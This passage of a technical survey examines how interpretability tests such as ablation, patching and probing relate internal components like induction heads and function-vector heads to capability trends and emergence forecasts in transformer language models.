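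The share of the trend that a component accounts for also depends on the scale used for the score. Suppose the score rises from 0.50 to 0.95 before ablation and from 0.40 to 0.80 after it. In percentage points, the component accounts for 11% of the rise. In log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, it accounts for 39%, because the same drop in score is a larger change in log odds when the score is near 1. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the result.

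### Induction heads and in-context learning

Researchers have applied more of these tests to induction heads than to most components. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what follows. They measured it as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. Across 34 transformers, this difference typically rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which lack induction heads, never learned much from context.

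The two changes clearly occur together, but a third could have caused both. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine the work of different layers, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form at once. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so the match in timing is weaker evidence for those models.

They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to build. In the modified models, each head $h$ could get information about the previous token without an earlier head, by mixing the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

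$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

The model learns $\alpha^h$ in training, and $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. A single layer can then search for a position by the token before it. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This comes close to a supply test, but the change provides the means to build an induction head rather than the head itself. It could also have helped other mechanisms that need the previous token.

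Olsson and colleagues found that removing the induction heads from small models without MLP layers eliminated almost all in-context learning. The result was less conclusive for small models with MLPs, and they did not run the ablations on their full-scale models. They describe the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as correlational. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied random sequences and also performed more abstract tasks. One of these heads classified short phrases by pattern, giving about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category. These examples make it plausible that induction heads contribute to more than copying, but they don't measure how large that contribution is.

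In-context learning stayed near 0.4 nats in models of many different sizes, which is the most awkward result for a study of scaling. Induction heads may explain why in-context learning rises during training and why one-layer and two-layer models differ. Beyond two layers, it improves little with size by this measure, so there is little of a scaling trend for induction heads to explain.

#### Other heads for few-shot tasks

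Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean how well a model does a task after seeing a few solved examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt tested whether induction heads are responsible for this *few-shot* ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with heads that produce *function vectors*. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes these vectors as representing a task, such as naming a country's capital, and reports that some of the heads with the greatest influence on them don't behave like induction heads on random repeated text.

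To find the heads that carry function vectors, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average on intact prompts and measured how far this moved the model towards the correct answer. The top 2% of heads by this measure had little or no overlap with the top 2% of induction heads. But they typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so an experiment that removed induction heads would also remove many function vector heads.

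Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by removing each kind of head while sparing the strongest 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two effects were about equal.

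The result reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this difference more than function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The two studies therefore contradict each other less than they first appear to, because they use the same name for the different behaviours they explain.

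Function-vector heads pass the removal test for few-shot accuracy but not the change-together test. Their scores showed no clear trend with model size. They were highest in Pythia's 1- and 1.4-billion-parameter models and very low in Pythia-70m and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Larger models may use more such heads, or their later layers may make better use of the same signal. Either would make the heads more important without making the strongest ones stronger, but the study doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

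The supply test succeeded within single models. Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the best function-vector heads for a task and inserted the sum a third of the way through the layers while the model read a prompt with shuffled answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia-2.8b. However, each vector came from the model that received it. Explaining a trend across sizes would require translating a large model's vector for a small one, perhaps with a learned map like the ones Chen and colleagues used to stitch models together.

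Removing a component from a finished model also may not show what that component did during training. In Pythia, induction heads formed around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads formed. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. They speculate that induction heads help a model learn function vectors. If so, a model might need induction heads to acquire few-shot ability but not to use it. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training.

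### Attention patterns supplied to an earlier checkpoint

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, uses the supply test more directly. They studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. For each task they used a single prompt, such as a list of numbers that repeats and stops just before its last item. They counted the ability as present once the model gave the correct next token the highest probability, and searched the saved checkpoints for the first one where this happened.

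The probability of the correct token usually jumped between that checkpoint and the one before it. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and saved each head's attention pattern, the weights it assigned to the tokens. They inserted one pattern at a time into the earlier checkpoint and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. Inserting the patterns from the top 16 heads together recovered most of the jump.

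The earlier checkpoint kept its own value vectors, so it could already use the right information once it attended to the right tokens. In the number-list task, two of the 16 heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to recognisable patterns, one attending to the previous token and the other to the item to copy. These results are better evidence of a cause than the timing alone.

Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads for helping on the same prompt they then used to measure the recovery, which makes the recovery look somewhat stronger than it is. When they repeated the selection on several copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter model, the chosen sets had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.05 for random heads. In one of the seven runs, the overlap was only 0.07. A stricter experiment would choose the heads on some prompts and supply their patterns on others.

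#### From checkpoints to sizes

The patch is between two checkpoints of the same model, usually 1,000 steps apart, rather than between models of different sizes. It shows what a model lacked just before it learned the task. To explain why larger models learned the tasks earlier and on more of the seeds, we would also need to know why they learn the patterns sooner.

Baherwani and colleagues studied artificial tasks where they knew the correct attention pattern. In one task, a one-layer transformer had to predict 16 bits, each of which depended on whether three particular earlier bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then fell suddenly as attention heads learned to attend to the positions needed for another output bit. When they pushed the attention towards the correct positions from the start, the model learned the task almost immediately. This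 supports their claim that finding the pattern is the hard part.

Adding heads consistently lowered the final loss. Even when the researchers split a fixed total width of 128 among more heads, the model with 128 one-dimensional heads learned the bit task quickly. They suggest that each head can learn a useful pattern independently, so a model with more heads has more chances to learn it. This is a plausible link to model size, since Pythia-410m has 384 heads and Pythia-70m has 48. However, extra layers made the bit task harder to learn, and very narrow heads slowed learning on a second artificial task. The patterns in both tasks also depended on fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to attend to a different place in each text.

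Attention patterns may be easier to test directly across model sizes than most components. Two models with the same tokenizer produce attention patterns of the same dimensions on a given prompt, however wide the models are. A researcher could copy the patterns from a 410-million-parameter model into a 70-million-parameter model that never learned the task. Matching heads between the models would still be difficult, and the small model might lack the right values or later processing. If the small model could do the task on new prompts with the copied patterns, this would show that it had failed because it lacked them.

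### Representations that improve with the score

Farrugia-Roberts trained small transformers in which an internal change can be measured more cleanly, because the ideal representation (the probabilities of the three hidden states) is known. The probe's error fell along with the prediction loss, but so far this shows only that the two change together, and only over training time, not model size.

In the longest run, the probe error eventually rose again and then seemed to level off, so the representation was not steadily approaching the ideal. Farrugia-Roberts gives a simple account of how this could happen. Suppose the network's internal values $\gamma(n)$ after $n$ steps approach a point $\alpha$ that the network can reach, while the ideal encoding is at $\beta = \alpha + \delta$, a short distance away. If the squared distance to $\alpha$ falls as $An^{-E}$, the squared distance to the ideal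 is

$$\lVert\beta-\gamma(n)\rVert^2 = An^{-E} - 2\,(\gamma(n)-\alpha)\cdot\delta + \lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

Early in training, the power-law term dominates. By the end, only $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ remains. In between, the network may pass close to the ideal on its way to $\alpha$, in which case the error falls and then rises. For example, if the values move along a line from 1 towards 0 and the ideal is at 0.1, the squared error falls from 0.81 to zero and then rises to 0.01. Farrugia-Roberts used this account to predict the levelling off before it appeared, but the fitted version doesn't match the measured curves.

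A stricter test is to check, across the 16 seeds, whether the runs with a more accurate representation at a given step also predict better at that step. If they don't, the two curves may fall together only because the representation and the predictions both improve with training. A removal test would erase the encoded probabilities and measure the loss, and a supply test would replace the values at an early checkpoint with the correct ones. Repeating the experiment with networks of several sizes, which Farrugia-Roberts leaves to future work, would connect the result to a scaling trend in the usual sense.

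#### Information that hardly changes with size

A probe can also rule out an explanation. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no judgements of validity. The smallest model answered "yes" every time and was 50% accurate, while the largest was 94% accurate. A gain in knowledge doesn't explain most of this difference, because the smallest model already had most of the information. A probe's score for separating valid from invalid cases was 0.964 in the smallest model and 0.989 in the largest.

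Much of this could have been discovered without a probe. The difference between the smallest model's logits for "yes" and "no" separated the cases with a score of 0.887. But the model's threshold for saying "no" was misplaced, and accuracy closely followed the size of this error across different wordings and answer labels. An account of the trend therefore has to explain why larger models set the threshold better, and it would be a mistake to start by looking for a component that stores facts about validity.

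Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a similar gap over a much wider range. In six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, probes could read the variable behind the correct answer almost perfectly from step 1,000 onwards, but the models' outputs took much longer to reflect it. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the outputs' score for separating the answers rose from 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, to 0.91 by the end of training. The information was readable throughout, so its presence can't explain the improvement.

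Xun then tried a supply test by pushing the internal values along the direction the probe used. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this had no more effect on the answer than a push in a random direction. In four it made the answers worse, and in one it helped. The experiment altered one layer at a time in one simple way, so the models might still use the variable in some other way. But it is good evidence that a direction that lets a probe read a variable may not be one that can be used to change the behaviour.

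### Prediction without a causal role

Conversely, a component can predict behaviour well without producing it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training data fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other also requiring proper nesting. All the models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in the training data, but they disagreed on strings such as ")(", which satisfy only the counting rule.

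The researchers examined attention on ordinary strings, where the rules agree, and looked for heads that distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Knowing whether a model had these heads improved predictions of which rule it would follow, even when the researchers already knew its depth and other training settings. But when they ablated the heads, they found that some worked against the nesting rule. In a second experiment, on forming English questions, an attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would follow, but ablating the heads changed nothing.

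Li and colleagues argue that such signals are still useful, because a structure can indicate that a model has learned a rule even if the structure doesn't carry out the rule. That is reasonable for choosing a reliable model, but the same heads would be misleading as an explanation of why larger models follow a rule more often, since strengthening some of them would make a model follow the rule less.

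### Forecasting abilities from internal signals

The most detailed forecasts of when an ability will appear concern induction, because researchers already know that a previous-token head forms first. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. The models learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The forecasting alarm went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10. The runs learned to copy in nearly the same order as their alarms went off (rank correlation 0.977), and the alarms came a median of 975 steps ahead.

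A rule based on training loss had the same rank correlation as the internal signal, but the internal signal was better because it gave earlier warning. The loss rule's median warning was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight.

Howe also trained 15 models that couldn't learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and the rule raised no alarms for them. But in a language where knowing the previous token was useful for other reasons, the rule raised false alarms in all ten runs that couldn't learn induction. Requiring an early behavioural sign of copying as well as the previous-token head removed the false alarms. A component that one ability depends on can form because it helps with something else, so a forecasting rule needs to be tested on models that have the component but never gain the ability.

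Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the length of the warning. The ratio between the two times stayed fairly constant, with copying appearing at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Howe fixed a range around this ratio in advance, and all five runs at a new learning rate fell within it. These results come from very small models and cover a single ability.

#### Forecasts for public models

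Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, used a similar rule on public models. Dong fitted the ratio between the formation of previous-token heads and induction heads on five Pythia models, got 1.241, and applied that value unchanged to six others. The median error was 5%. Random heads gave a median error of 42.5%, which Dong treats as equivalent to guessing.

Random heads are an easy baseline to beat, though. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), by Aoyama and Wilcox, shows that batch size and context length predict when induction heads form, without any measurement inside the model. That method couldn't rank Howe's 30 runs, because they all had the same settings, but it may be enough for Pythia. Induction appeared at about 2.1 billion tokens in all five sets of Pythia checkpoints that Howe examined. Five of Dong's six test models were versions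 of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, so predicting the same point in training for every model might have done nearly as well.

Dong's result for OLMo-1B is more informative because that model has a different architecture, tokenizer and data. Its ratio was 1.244, very close to the Pythia value, but it is only one model.

Theory gives some reason for caution about forecasting other abilities. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses how heads learn to copy and concludes that, with standard softmax attention, the change is discontinuous and gives no advance signal. Dong presents the induction forecasts as a counterexample. The two may be compatible, since a head could show no sign of its own before it forms but depend on another head whose earlier formation provides a warning. The forecasting rule cannot be applied to abilities with no known precursor.

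#### Forecasts of test scores

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, using only its internal values as it read each question. They compared several predictors on a checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B. The scores below are the probability that a predictor ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5.

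| Predictor | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Small transformer reading the model's layers | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

On average, the linear probe was no better than loss, and only the more complex reader had a clear advantage. The complex reader cut evaluation time from about an hour to three minutes, and a reader trained on one checkpoint also worked on later ones. But it had to be trained on thousands of questions that the model had already attempted. It may have partly learned which questions are hard for any model, which would make it useful for monitoring without identifying what had improved inside this model. A reader given only the text of the questions would be a good control.

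Simpler internal measures have done worse. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined the effective rank of the matrix that produces a model's logits. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that a matrix makes substantial use of. It and related measures mostly reflected training settings and were poor indicators of performance.

Behavioural methods are the benchmark for predictions across model size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a two-stage forecast from loss with relative errors of 5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 13-billion-parameter model. Another method fine-tunes small models on a task to predict when larger ones will do it without fine-tuning, but it works only up to about four times the scale of the models tested. The internal forecasts are easier in one respect, because they can use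 early measurements of the model whose later performance they predict. Even Dong's forecast for Pythia-1b, which was outside the range of sizes used to fit the ratio, needed measurements from early in that model's training. To compete with behavioural methods across model size, a researcher would have to measure a component only in small models, predict a larger model's score before training it, and get a smaller error than a forecast from loss.
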